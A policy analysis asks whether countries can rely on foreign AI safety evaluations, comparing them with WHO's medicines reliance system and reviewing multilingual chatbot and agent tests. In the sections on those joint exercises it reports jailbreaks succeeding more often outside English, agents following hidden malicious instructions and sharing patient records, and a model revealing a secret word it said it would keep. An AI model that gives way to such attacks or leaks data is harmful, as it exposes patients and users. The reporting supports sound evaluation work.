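Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix weaknesses in important software first. This helps only until attackers have a comparable model, and open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, limit how long that takes.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Claude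 Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI considers these attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The estimated lag may slightly overstate how much time defenders have, because the institute made no special effort to get the best out of the open models. The estimate applies only to cyber capabilities, so a health ministry should not use it to guess when open models will be able to help with biological weapons. UK AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model with GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber skills would appear between March and June 2027.

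In November 2026 the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. It attributed the rise largely to attackers combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. Basic measures such as installing updates promptly and strictly controlling accounts therefore still help, and a government can take them without access to any restricted model.

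A state outside the access programmes mostly loses the four to seven months that organisations with access can spend testing their own systems against the strongest models. Access is uneven even among rich countries. British banks were still waiting for Mythos in late May, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. An excluded ministry benefits when a company with access repairs widely used software, if the ministry's hospitals install the update. But software the ministry commissioned itself, such as a national patient register, gets no such help unless someone with access agrees to examine it.

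## Would the medicines regulators' reliance system work for AI?

Health ministries have faced a similar problem with medicines for decades. Reviewing a new drug takes people who can check trial data, chemistry and factory inspections, and many countries have too few of them. The World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) estimates that around 70% of countries have weak or inadequate systems for evaluating and authorising medical products. These countries still have to decide which drugs to allow, so many use other regulators' assessments.

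WHO set up its first reliance scheme for medicines in 1969. Today's system has written rules, a way of grading regulators and some measured results, none of which exists for foreign AI evaluations. Much of it could work for a finished product such as the hospital assistant. It would help far less with frontier risks, mainly because a country can't protect itself from a dangerous model by refusing to approve it.

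The distinction between reliance and recognition also comes from medicines regulation. Recognition there usually needs binding legal provisions, according to WHO's *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020), a consultation draft of guidance that WHO adopted soon afterwards.

### From a closed list to graded regulators

A regulator that relies on others' work first has to choose whose to trust. For years WHO and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, pointed buyers and smaller regulators to a group of "stringent regulatory authorities". Regulators qualified through their ties to the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree technical standards. The American, European and Japanese regulators qualified as ICH members, the Swiss and Canadian ones as ICH observers,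 and a few others, such as Australia's, through binding mutual recognition agreements with a member. Only ties that existed before October 23, 2015 counted.

*WHO-listed authorities (WLA) framework* (2024), a study by WHO staff, collects the criticisms of this list. No new regulator could join it, most of its members were in the industrialised north, and the word "stringent" implied that other regulators were lax. A listed regulator also counted as stringent for every product and every task, even though the ICH had no mandate to assess how well regulators did their jobs.

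WHO began benchmarking national regulators with a common tool in 2016. Independent experts rate each regulator at one of four maturity levels after examining its legal and organisational framework and eight functions, including drug approval, inspections, laboratory testing and the monitoring of side effects. Level 3, WHO's target for an acceptable regulator, means a stable, well-functioning and integrated system. Mozambique reached level 3 for medicines and imported vaccines in August 2026, according to WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*.

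A regulator can have good procedures on paper and still make poor decisions, so a regulator at level 3 or above must also pass a performance evaluation to become a WHO-Listed Authority. The listing covers only the functions and products that WHO has evaluated. WHO evaluated the performance of Indonesia's regulator from August 2024 to November 2025, including how it had handled applications, and then listed it only for vaccines.

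The list grew from 39 agencies in August 2025 to 41, from 39 countries, that December, when WHO added the regulators of Australia and Indonesia (WHO, 2025). By then it included all the former stringent authorities. Indonesia's regulator was the first from a middle-income country to qualify on its own, so the new list has only begun to correct the old list's geographic imbalance.

The WHO study also found problems with the new system. Even a participant from a WHO regional office was unsure how the listing differed from the higher maturity levels. Others complained that the process was burdensome and that politicians pressed for their own regulator to be listed. WHO or the participants' employers had selected the 27 people in the study, so it may well understate the criticism.

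Medical devices are at an earlier stage. In July 2026 WHO (2026) published an interim list of 12 device regulators, including those of Brazil, China, Russia, Singapore and the United States, with the European network counted as one. WHO built it from an existing list and from membership of the management committee of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, and will evaluate the regulators' performance later. Until then, a regulator can qualify by belonging to a group, which was a main complaint about how the stringent authorities were chosen. WHO leaves regulators and buyers to decide whether to use the list and to take responsibility for using it.

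### How one drug went through the system

Lenacapavir, made by the American company Gilead, is an injection given every six months to prevent HIV infection. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assessed it under a procedure for medicines intended for use outside the European Union and published a favourable opinion in July 2025.

EMA assessed Gilead's trial evidence itself. *Global regulatory collaboration for the assessment of lenacapavir* (Kristyanto, González-Tomé and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials with more than 12,000 participants in total. Gilead's primary analysis compared infections among people on lenacapavir with an estimate of the background rate. EMA's committee judged this comparison unreliable because the background estimate came from everyone screened for the trials, including people who already had HIV, whereas only people without HIV could enter the randomised part.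 The committee relied instead on a comparison with daily pills. In the trial in women, nobody on lenacapavir became infected, and in the other trial the infection rate was 89% lower than with the pills. A regulator that reads the full assessment gets this kind of criticism along with the company's results.

A national regulator can use EMA's work through WHO's collaborative registration procedure. WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018) gives the rules, and EMA's *WHO collaborative procedure for registering medicines through reliance* explains who supplies which document.

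1. The company consents to sharing. It also asks EMA to validate a summary of the drug's main quality characteristics, which other regulators will use to confirm that they have the same product.
2. The company sends the national regulator its dossier. WHO passes on EMA's full assessment and inspection reports through a secure platform. These contain commercially sensitive details that the public versions leave out, so the people who read them must be bound by confidentiality undertakings. If anyone has removed material from a report, the report must indicate what kind and how much.
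3. The national regulator has 30 days to decide whether to use the procedure for this drug. It checks that the formulation, specifications and manufacturing sites match, down to the particular block or unit of a factory.
4. It reviews whatever might differ locally. It might check whether the drug stays stable in the country's climate, whether the label suits local practice, and whether the plan for managing risks is realistic. WHO suggests adopting the foreign regulator's conclusions on everything else and not retesting samples before approval.
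5. It approves or refuses the drug within 90 days, and it answers for that decision. It can reject a drug that EMA has endorsed.

Zambia's regulator approved lenacapavir after 12 working days and Zimbabwe's after 18, according to the WHO press release carried in allAfrica's *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time* (2025). These figures make the procedure look slightly faster than it is. Under WHO's rules, the clock starts only when the regulator has a valid application and the confidential reports, and it stops while the company answers questions. EMA had also already spent 120 days on an accelerated assessment, instead of the usual 210. Experts from Zambia, Zimbabwe and six other countries outside the EU had contributed to that assessment, so the two regulators knew the drug before the application arrived.

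By July 2026 lenacapavir had 18 approvals worldwide and seven more pending, according to AVAC's *Lenacapavir Regulatory Approvals* (2026). Eswatini and Lesotho use a shorter route, issuing an import licence based on South Africa's approval and WHO prequalification, WHO's endorsement of a product for purchase by UN agencies and others.

South Africa's and WHO's opinions on lenacapavir both depended partly on the European Medicines Agency (EMA), so they were not fully independent. South Africa reviewed the drug in collaboration with EMA, and WHO prequalified it in 36 days on the basis of EMA's opinion, as WHO's *First lenacapavirs prequalified* (2025) explains. In its 2020 draft, WHO advised regulators to rely on an original assessment, not on a decision that itself rested entirely on reliance. The same caution applies to AI, because if three governments cite one institute's test of a model,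 a fourth government still has only one test to rely on.

### How much faster, and how many use it?

Lenacapavir was unusually urgent, so earlier applications are a better guide to the typical gain. Between 2015 and mid-2021, companies made 88 applications under the version of the procedure that uses stringent authorities' assessments. Regulators in 23 countries granted 59 approvals, covering 16 medicines. They reported that their reviews took about 40% less time on average than their own fastest national procedures. These figures are the regulators' own, and companies may have chosen drugs that were likely to pass, but the gain is large enough that it is probably real.

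Uptake was slow, with 59 approvals in six and a half years, or about nine a year. Each medicine was approved in fewer than four countries on average. Participation has since grown to 69 countries and the Caribbean Community, although a country can join and still handle few applications.

Approval also doesn't ensure that clinics have a drug. *An Innovation Withheld* (Matendawafa, Richards and colleagues, 2026) found that lenacapavir's rollout had reached only 8 to 12 African countries, although licensing agreements covered 120 countries worldwide.

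### Joint reviews in Africa

Poorer states can also assess a drug together. The regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started a scheme called ZAZIBONA in 2013, and other southern African countries have since joined. A company submits the same dossier to several members. One country's reviewers write the first assessment, another's check it, and reviewers from the participating countries meet to agree on a recommendation. Each regulator then makes its own decision, so a drug can be on sale in one member state before another has approved it.

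The African Medicines Agency, an African Union body based in Rwanda, is meant to coordinate work like this across the continent. It supports national regulators and does not replace them. Its founding treaty came into force in November 2021, but its first director-general was appointed only in 2025, so it has not had time to build a record comparable with EMA's.

Joint review gives reviewers practice on real applications, which they don't get from reading a finished foreign report. That would be one reason for several states to share an AI evaluator.

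### Where the medicines system struggles

Conditions in the receiving country may differ from those the original assessors had in mind. People who take lenacapavir need an HIV test before every injection, because the virus can become resistant to the drug if they are already infected. EMA's advice calls for two kinds of test, and for following local guidelines where both are not available. A regulator in a country with few laboratories must decide whether that is good enough. Involving outside experts early helps, and EMA learned about the eight countries' health and monitoring systems from their regulators.

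Some regulators worry that their reviewers will lose their skills if they mostly read other people's reports. The evidence for this is thin. Regulators in the early years of WHO's procedure said they had learned from the detailed assessments, but nobody had tested their reviewers before and after. In its draft guidance, WHO takes the concern seriously enough to tell regulators to keep expertise for work where they can't rely on others, such as monitoring side effects and approving locally made products.

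Distrust is better documented. Companies reported that some regulators in the scheme still demanded their own factory inspections or laboratory tests, which cancels much of the benefit. WHO's draft suggests building trust gradually, starting with lower-risk products and exchanges of reports. Regulators said the main causes of delay were incomplete dossiers and differences between a company's dossier and the one the foreign regulator had assessed. Some also struggled with power cuts and poor internet connections.

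### Is there a fixed AI product to approve?

This system would need at least six things to work for AI: a fixed product, agreed standards, access to the confidential file, a neutral body that grades evaluators, legal power to refuse a product, and monitoring after approval. The following analysis covers how far each exists, which often differs between the hospital assistant and the frontier model it runs on.

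For an open-weight model, a technician can check in minutes whether a local copy of the model file exactly matches the one evaluated abroad. This is a stricter test of sameness than any drug regulator can apply to a tablet, but it is no longer enough once someone retrains the model or runs it with different software.

A ministry that uses a hosted model may know little more than the model's name. The developer can change the filters or hidden instructions without changing the name, and the hospital's supplier can change its own software too. Anthropic's August 2026 change to its biology safeguards, for example, did not require a new model. Developers could solve much of this problem by giving every configuration an identifier and telling customers about material changes. Drug companies already have a similar duty to tell participating regulators about any relevant change within 30 days of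 the original regulator's approval.

The pace of AI releases is harder to deal with. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. A regulator that received a complete file that day and used its full 90 days would have decided on November 30, when Fable 5.2 was already out. A review as quick as Zambia's would have kept up, but Zambia had EMA's finished assessment to work from, and EMA needed 120 days. A hospital could avoid some of the problem by staying on an older version for as long as the developer offers it.

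Unlike a medicine, an AI model can become more capable without being changed. Its measured abilities increase when people give it better tools or, as UK AISI found, a larger computing budget. A government could confirm that it has exactly the model a foreign institute tested in March and still be wrong about what people can do with it in December. Medicines regulation doesn't deal with this problem well, because a change to the product normally triggers a new review. Assessments of frontier models would probably also need an expiry date.

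### Standards and the confidential file

Drug companies submit their evidence in a common format, and regulators broadly agree on what a good trial looks like. The Network's July 2026 guidance on automated tests is a first step towards similar standards for AI. Governments could extend it to a standard dossier covering the version tested, the safeguards, the number of attempts and the evaluator's access, which would mostly require drafting and agreement.

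Agreeing on what counts as an acceptable result would be much harder. EMA could weigh lenacapavir's benefits against its risks because the drug had one purpose and a defined group of users. A frontier model can help a nurse write a letter or a criminal break into a hospital, and no single judgement of benefit and risk covers both uses. Developers' own danger thresholds also differ. The hospital assistant, however, has a stated purpose, so a regulator could set an acceptable rate of dosing errors for it, much as it would for a device.

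A more basic problem with sharing confidential files is that most AI models have no equivalent of EMA's assessment. EMA reviewed all the main evidence on lenacapavir and reached a conclusion about its use, whereas an AI institute usually runs its own tests for a few dangers and publishes some of the results. The nearest things to a full file are the confidential reports that some developers send to the EU's AI Office. If the developers consented, the AI Office might be able to share versions of these reports with other governments under agreements like WHO's. But a leaked report on how a model helps with biological weapons could do far more damage than a leaked drug formula, so the AI Office would probably have to withhold the most sensitive sections. WHO's rule that readers must be told what is missing would then be worth copying.

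Drug companies consent to sharing the file because it gets them into a market sooner. AI developers can already sell in most countries without handing anything over. A poor country therefore has little leverage to get the file unless it can offer or withhold something the developer wants, such as a government contract.

### Who would grade the evaluators?

WHO grades drug regulators, but nobody does the same for AI institutes. The Network doesn't grade its members, although a government might treat membership as a mark of quality. That would repeat the mistake made with the stringent authorities, because governments formed the Network by invitation and agreement, without first measuring how well each institute tested models.

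Listing institutes by function would suit AI better. A grading body might list UK AISI for cyber evaluations but not for clinical safety, where it has less of a record. Indonesia's medicines regulator, similarly, is listed only for vaccines. The body could grade institutes by giving them a model with known weaknesses and checking which ones they find, or by asking two institutes to test the same model separately and comparing their reports.

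Such a body would take years to build. WHO introduced its benchmarking tool in 2016 and completed the first evaluations of listed authorities in 2023, and it started with regulators that had decades of decisions to examine. AI institutes have existed for about three years. Governments would also have to accept unwelcome results. WHO's staff describe political pressure over medicines, and the pressure would probably be worse for AI, where much of the work concerns national security. A modest version could start sooner, with outside experts reviewing how an institute tests and reports without giving it an overall grade.

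### The power to refuse

A drug regulator can ban the sale of a medicine, and customs officers can stop it at the border. Smugglers get round this, but the threat of a ban still gives manufacturers some reason to answer the regulator's questions. Most governments have no comparable power over AI models, which people can use or download over the internet.

The health ministry controls what public hospitals buy. In many countries, software that recommends a dose also counts as a medical device, which a regulator can refuse to authorise. The device system is the most promising place to start because these powers and regulators already exist, and IMDRF (2026), the device regulators' forum, has published a guide to building reliance programmes. A ministry could rely on a listed regulator's review of the assistant and spend its own time checking how the assistant handles Kiswahili notes and the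 drugs that rural clinics stock. It would first have to confirm that the regulator had reviewed this product for this use, since a regulator on WHO's interim list may have little experience with language models.

Refusing approval protects a country much less from frontier AI risks than from harmful medicines. If Zambia had rejected lenacapavir, Zambians would have avoided any harm from the drug but lost its benefits. If Zambia banned a model that is good at hacking, a criminal in another country could still use it to attack Zambian hospitals. The decision that matters belongs to the developer or the government where it is based. A relying state can use foreign evidence to prepare, as Singapore and Australia did after the Mythos test, but borrowing the medicines system wouldn't let it keep the danger out.

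### After approval

Approval of a medicine starts a long period of monitoring. Under WHO's procedure, the company must tell participating regulators about safety restrictions, suspensions and withdrawals. National regulators also collect reports of side effects from doctors and patients. But the handling of changes after approval has been a weak point, and regulators, companies and the stringent authorities asked for clearer guidance on it.

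Parts of such a system exist for AI. California and the European Union require developers to report certain serious incidents to their authorities. A ministry elsewhere has no general right to those reports, but its contract could require the supplier to disclose serious failures in other countries and to give notice before changing the model. Developers may resist such terms from a small buyer, so several ministries would do better to agree on the same clause.

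The ministry would also need reports from its own hospitals. Doctors can often recognise a bad reaction to a drug from the patient's symptoms, but a wrong dose suggested by an assistant may look like an ordinary prescribing error. To trace such mistakes, hospitals would have to record when staff used the assistant, which version it was and what it recommended. Repeated application testing could catch some changes that the supplier had not reported.

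## Do foreign evaluations cover locally important harms?

A foreign institute can test a model thoroughly for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control without learning whether the model gives wrong doses or can handle notes in Kiswahili. Some critics, including Liz Orembo in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (July 2026), see this as a general fault in how governments test AI. Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, a policy research organisation, and sits on a committee developing Kenya's AI policy.

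Orembo distinguishes frontier risks, which she calls model risks, from deployment risks. The institutes mostly study frontier risks. She argues that ordinary systems are already threatening people's livelihoods in Africa. Her examples are credit scoring that excludes informal workers, digital identity schemes that people can't refuse, automated welfare decisions with no appeal, and medical translation in languages nobody tested. A model could therefore pass every frontier test and still do harm in another country, where different people and institutions would be using it.

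She adds that, as a remedy, a developer's transparency report relies on courts, regulators and journalists to act on it, so it may change very little where they are weak.

A model can pass frontier tests and still fail in a clinic, but this doesn't show that foreign institutes are testing the wrong things. Orembo lists kinds of harm, not documented cases, and gives no figures for how common they are. Several of her examples need not involve a frontier model at all. British testers could test a model in more languages and still not learn whether a welfare office hears appeals, because that depends on the office. Errors in medical translation, however, come partly from the model, and anyone with speakers of the right languages could look for them. Her argument is therefore better as a case for local testing than as a criticism of foreign institutes. Orembo wants African institutions to produce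 the missing evidence, probably through a shared regional institute.

### What governments and the UN's scientists said

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, and more than 60 ministers attended. The safety session focused on making national frameworks compatible. According to Orembo, a Pakistani delegate objected that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and a South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that evidence about AI's risks will be concentrated where AI infrastructure is.

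These complaints were more about who has influence than about particular missing tests, and they weren't a rejection of shared standards. Paula Bogantes Zamora, the Costa Rican minister who co-chaired the session, called for shared standards and evidence to connect countries' different approaches, according to eTrade for all. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) warned that developing countries risked entrenching their dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own national data.

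A few days before the meeting, the UN had released a preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The panel's 40 members serve independently of governments and companies, according to the United Nations (2026). The panel largely agrees with Orembo on deployment risks. It concluded that evaluators must assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, not just the model. It also found that research on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-speaking settings.

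One of the panel's examples resembles the health ministry's problem. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation systems working into or out of the language have translated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". The panel doesn't say how often such errors occur or whether one has injured a patient, but a hospital would want to know about even a rare error of this kind before letting staff rely on the software.

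The panel also describes an AI assistant in a national health app that assessed patients correctly 93% of the time, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product, which made about twice as many mistakes. This is a single comparison with few details, so a ministry can't use it to estimate how much better local products usually are.

However, the panel considered frontier risks a concern for poorer countries too. It warned that capabilities are improving faster than methods of managing risk, which could lead to catastrophe, and that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems.

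### Testing chatbots in ten languages

The institutes' Network has run two joint exercises that included Kiswahili. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which Singapore's institute ran the main tests and other members helped with translation and marking.

The exercise tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The testers started with 699 English prompts: 251 jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. Participants produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some of these languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable,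 meaning relevant and not helpful to someone planning harm. People then marked the answers too, and the published results use the human marks where they differed from the model's.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. That is a smaller gap than one might expect from Orembo's argument. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages.

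Some differences were larger than the averages suggest. Jailbreaks worked best, especially outside English. Japan's institute found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Japan is a rich country and its language is well represented online, so weak safeguards affect more than small languages. In Kiswahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 percentage points, so a Kenyan buyer might gain more from choosing the better model than from waiting for both to improve.

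Kenya's annotators also found failures that a total score would not explain. In one case, a model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. In another, the AI judge classified an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a non-refusal.

The judge's verdicts differed from the annotators' most often on Japanese (18.9% of answers), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). The figure for Kiswahili was 5% or less, but the annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have made them more likely to agree.

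A more basic limitation for the health ministry is that the exercise tested whether models handle harmful requests safely, not whether they answer honest questions correctly. A model could refuse every harmful request in Kiswahili and still confuse two drugs.

### Testing agents

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested agents rather than chatbots. Agents use software tools to carry out tasks. One part of the exercise covered cyberattacks. The other covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages, adding Hindi to the first exercise's list and dropping Cantonese and Malay. The report doesn't name the two models, but one was large and closed and the other was smaller and open-weight.

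Each model attempted 156 tasks per language with simulated tools, so that nobody could lose real money or data. Most of the tasks came from public benchmarks, though Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained a malicious instruction that the agent was meant to ignore. A third group were harmless requests that an agent could easily handle badly, such as a request to post a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

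Kenya's annotators recorded these pass rates in Kiswahili:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Larger closed model | Smaller open model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Openly harmful request, fraud | 64 | 39% | 19% |
| Openly harmful request, sensitive information | 29 | 21% | 0% |
| Hidden malicious instruction, fraud | 13 | 100% | 0% |
| Hidden malicious instruction, sensitive information | 25 | 68% | 48% |
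| Harmless request that needs care | 25 | 72% | 28% |
| All tasks | 156 | 51% | 20% |

Across all nine languages, the larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. Together, the two models passed about 40% of tasks in English and 35% in Kiswahili. Kiswahili was therefore close to average, and the testers found no consistent ranking of languages.

The gap is wider for openly harmful requests, which are the clearest test of safeguards. The larger model refused 49% of them in English and 33% in Kiswahili. The smaller one refused 33% in English and 13% in Kiswahili. These differences are large enough that the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain because there were only 93 such tasks and one run in each language.

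In Kiswahili, the larger model agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had consented. An English-speaking institute might have found the same weakness, since nothing about it is specific to Kiswahili. But countries differ on what counts as proper consent and who may see a record.

Agents could get low pass rates without being dangerous, because they also failed if they refused a harmless request or couldn't use the tools. In English, they failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Some of the simulated tools behaved unrealistically, and translation caused errors when it changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. The testers put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

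### Can AI judges replace local speakers?

AI judges can mark thousands of answers cheaply, which makes them attractive to a small country. In the agent exercise, the two judges' verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The developer of one judge claimed support only for English.

In Kiswahili, the judges disagreed with Kenya's annotators about 40% of the time. The annotators passed only about 35% of the answers, so a judge that failed every answer would have agreed with them slightly more often. A ministry that relied on either judge to mark Kiswahili tasks would have learned very little about which ones the agents had handled safely.

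When the judges erred, they were usually too lenient. In the first exercise, the judge also often accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. Leniency is especially bad for a buyer because it makes a product look safer than it is. In Mandarin, however, both judges in the agent exercise were stricter than the human annotators.

Human annotators also make mistakes. Korean annotators sometimes disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. But a second local speaker can check the first one's mark, and the two can discuss cases that depend on local law or customs.

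### What about current models?

The models tested are now old. The first exercise ran in the months up to February 2025, and the Network published the second that July. The scores are a poor basis for predicting how Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra will behave in Kiswahili.

Newer models may well have closed some of the gap. Fable 5.1's high average on its 42-language test suggests it understands many languages well, but the test didn't cover safeguards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that models still produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text, though the research it cites for this dates from 2024 and 2025. It also cites more recent work in which the performance gap between dominant and less-served languages was not narrowing.

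*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, provides newer evidence on AI judges. For this study, 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 answers (5% of the total) that GPT-4o had already marked. Agreement averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means two markers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. This is respectable, and *IndicSafe* attributes many of the disagreements to borderline cases. It suggests that the poor results for Kiswahili agents don't apply to every judge, language and task. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the best judges available in December 2026.

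A ministry has to test the model it plans to use to find out whether the old gaps remain or progress has removed them. The older exercises are still useful for designing that test, because a better model doesn't fix their main problems, such as literal translation and unreliable marking.

### Why frontier tests still matter to poorer countries

Orembo accepts that frontier risks are legitimate concerns. Poorer countries have another reason to care about them, because banning a model doesn't stop criminals abroad from using it against local hospitals. Testing the assistant on Kiswahili notes would give no warning of such an attack.

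The attackers behind the rise in attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in November 2026 often used cheap open models, which are equally available to someone attacking a hospital in Lusaka or in Leeds. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the Global South disproportionately exposed, because it relies on foreign software and has fewer resources to prevent attacks or recover from them. The British figures don't measure how many attacks poorer countries have suffered. Because research and reporting are concentrated in rich countries, a lack of published cases elsewhere would be weak evidence that attacks there are rare.

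AI also helps defenders. The panel reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, after using advanced models to look for them. It usually fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025. But attackers can study a published fix to work out what the flaw was, so a hospital that updates its computers months late could be in more danger than before.

The panel cites an estimate that people have used AI to turn images of 1.2 million children in 11 Global South countries into sexualised deepfakes. This harm comes from the capabilities of AI tools, but it is also local, because victims depend on their own police, schools and courts for help, so it doesn't fit neatly into either of Orembo's categories. An institute that looked only at weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would miss it, and so would a health ministry that tested only the products it buys.

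The case is similar for biological weapons, but the evidence is weaker. An outbreak could spread to countries where nobody had used the model that helped to cause it, and those with few laboratories would probably detect it late. The panel finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, but says that researchers poorly understand how large this risk is or under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic. Even if the probability turns out to be low, a poor country has good reason to want foreign institutes to keep investigating, because it could hardly do this work itself and would share in the consequences if nobody did.

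Frontier and deployment tests compete for money and specialists inside an institute, but much less inside the health ministry, because reading a British cyber report takes a day or two and costs nothing. The ministry can take frontier risks seriously and still spend most of its testing budget on clinics.

### What carries over from one country to another

Evidence that a model can do something carries over best to other countries. If GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a well-defended network in a British laboratory, a user anywhere with the same access can use the same skill, whatever language the victim speaks. Evidence that a model failed at a task carries over less well, since another tester might give the model better tools or more attempts. The likelihood of an attack also varies between countries, because it depends on who wants to attack and how well the target is defended.

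Results from foreign safeguard tests apply only partly elsewhere, because a model that refuses a request in English may accept it in another language, as both joint exercises found. This is a problem for rich countries too. An attacker in London could write to a model in Japanese or Kiswahili if that made it more likely to help, then translate the answer. An institute that tests safeguards only in English could therefore overestimate how well they protect its own country. This gives Britain its own reason to want good tests in Kiswahili, which Kenyan speakers could help provide.

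Failure rates in a particular use are the evaluation results least likely to hold in another country. They can change even if the model behaves identically everywhere. Suppose an assistant screens patients for a disease, correctly flags 90% of those who have it, and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, about 69% of the people it flags will be ill. In a village where 2% have it, only about 16% will be. The rest will be false alarms, each of which may send a healthy person on a long journey to a hospital.

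How often the ministry's assistant harms a patient also depends on the language of the notes, the drugs in stock and whether a pharmacist checks the dose, as well as on the model. If it made many dosing errors in a foreign trial, the ministry would have good reason to reject it or demand changes. Very few errors would be encouraging, but the clinics in that trial probably had more pharmacists than the ministry's.

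## Does joint testing give smaller participants capacity of their own?

Kenya's annotators caught mistakes in Kiswahili that the automated judges had missed, so the Network's other members clearly benefited from Kenya's help. It is less clear that Kenya gained the ability to run such a test itself, since there is no record of it running a model in a joint exercise. A government that can only contribute to others' tests has to wait until someone else wants to test for what worries it.

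Adan and colleagues, who have studied this problem in the most detail, call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. A team that publishes freely but loses its computing power when a project ends meets only part of this definition.

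### Control of the design and control of the resources

Design authority, the power to decide what a test covers and how it works, has two levels. The higher level is setting the rules, such as what counts as harm and how to score answers. The lower level is contributing tasks, data or languages within those rules. Singapore worked at the higher level when it wrote the annotators' guide to marking answers, and Kenya worked at the lower level when it wrote tasks about phishing.

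Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test needs. Adan and colleagues judge it by asking whether a provider could withdraw these resources at will. They therefore count a charity's grant as under the team's control while it lasts, but free credits from a cloud company as only partly under its control.

Suppose Kenyan police reported a new fraud in which criminals used an AI agent to impersonate a mobile-money company. Kenya's institute could write a test for it within days. If the institute depended on Singapore to run the test, it would have to wait until Singapore had time and agreed the test was worth running.

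Four arrangements follow from who holds each kind of authority:

- In extractive collaboration, outsiders control the resources and most or all of the design. In the multilingual exercise of February 2025, Kenya annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers, while Singapore ran the tests and led the overall analysis.
- In dependent innovation, a team designs its own test but needs someone else's resources to run it. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two sets of questions into six African languages for its Uhura benchmark. It then tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through their commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI.
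- In constrained independence, a team controls the design and at least some of the resources, but has too little money or labour to do much more. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, with their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers.
- In execution without design, an institute runs tests that others designed. The EU's AI Office did this in July 2025, when it was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Adan and colleagues found this arrangement only in the joint exercises.

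The label "extractive collaboration" covers very different cases. One is a Georgia Tech and Google Research study of medical models, which took information about African herbal remedies from published literature and had no authors from African institutions. Another is Kenya's part in the July 2025 exercise, where Kenya wrote new tasks and its staff were co-authors. A government deciding whether to join an exercise would learn more from the separate assessments of design and resources.

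### The twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Three researchers classified each project separately, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They did not publish their initial rate of disagreement.

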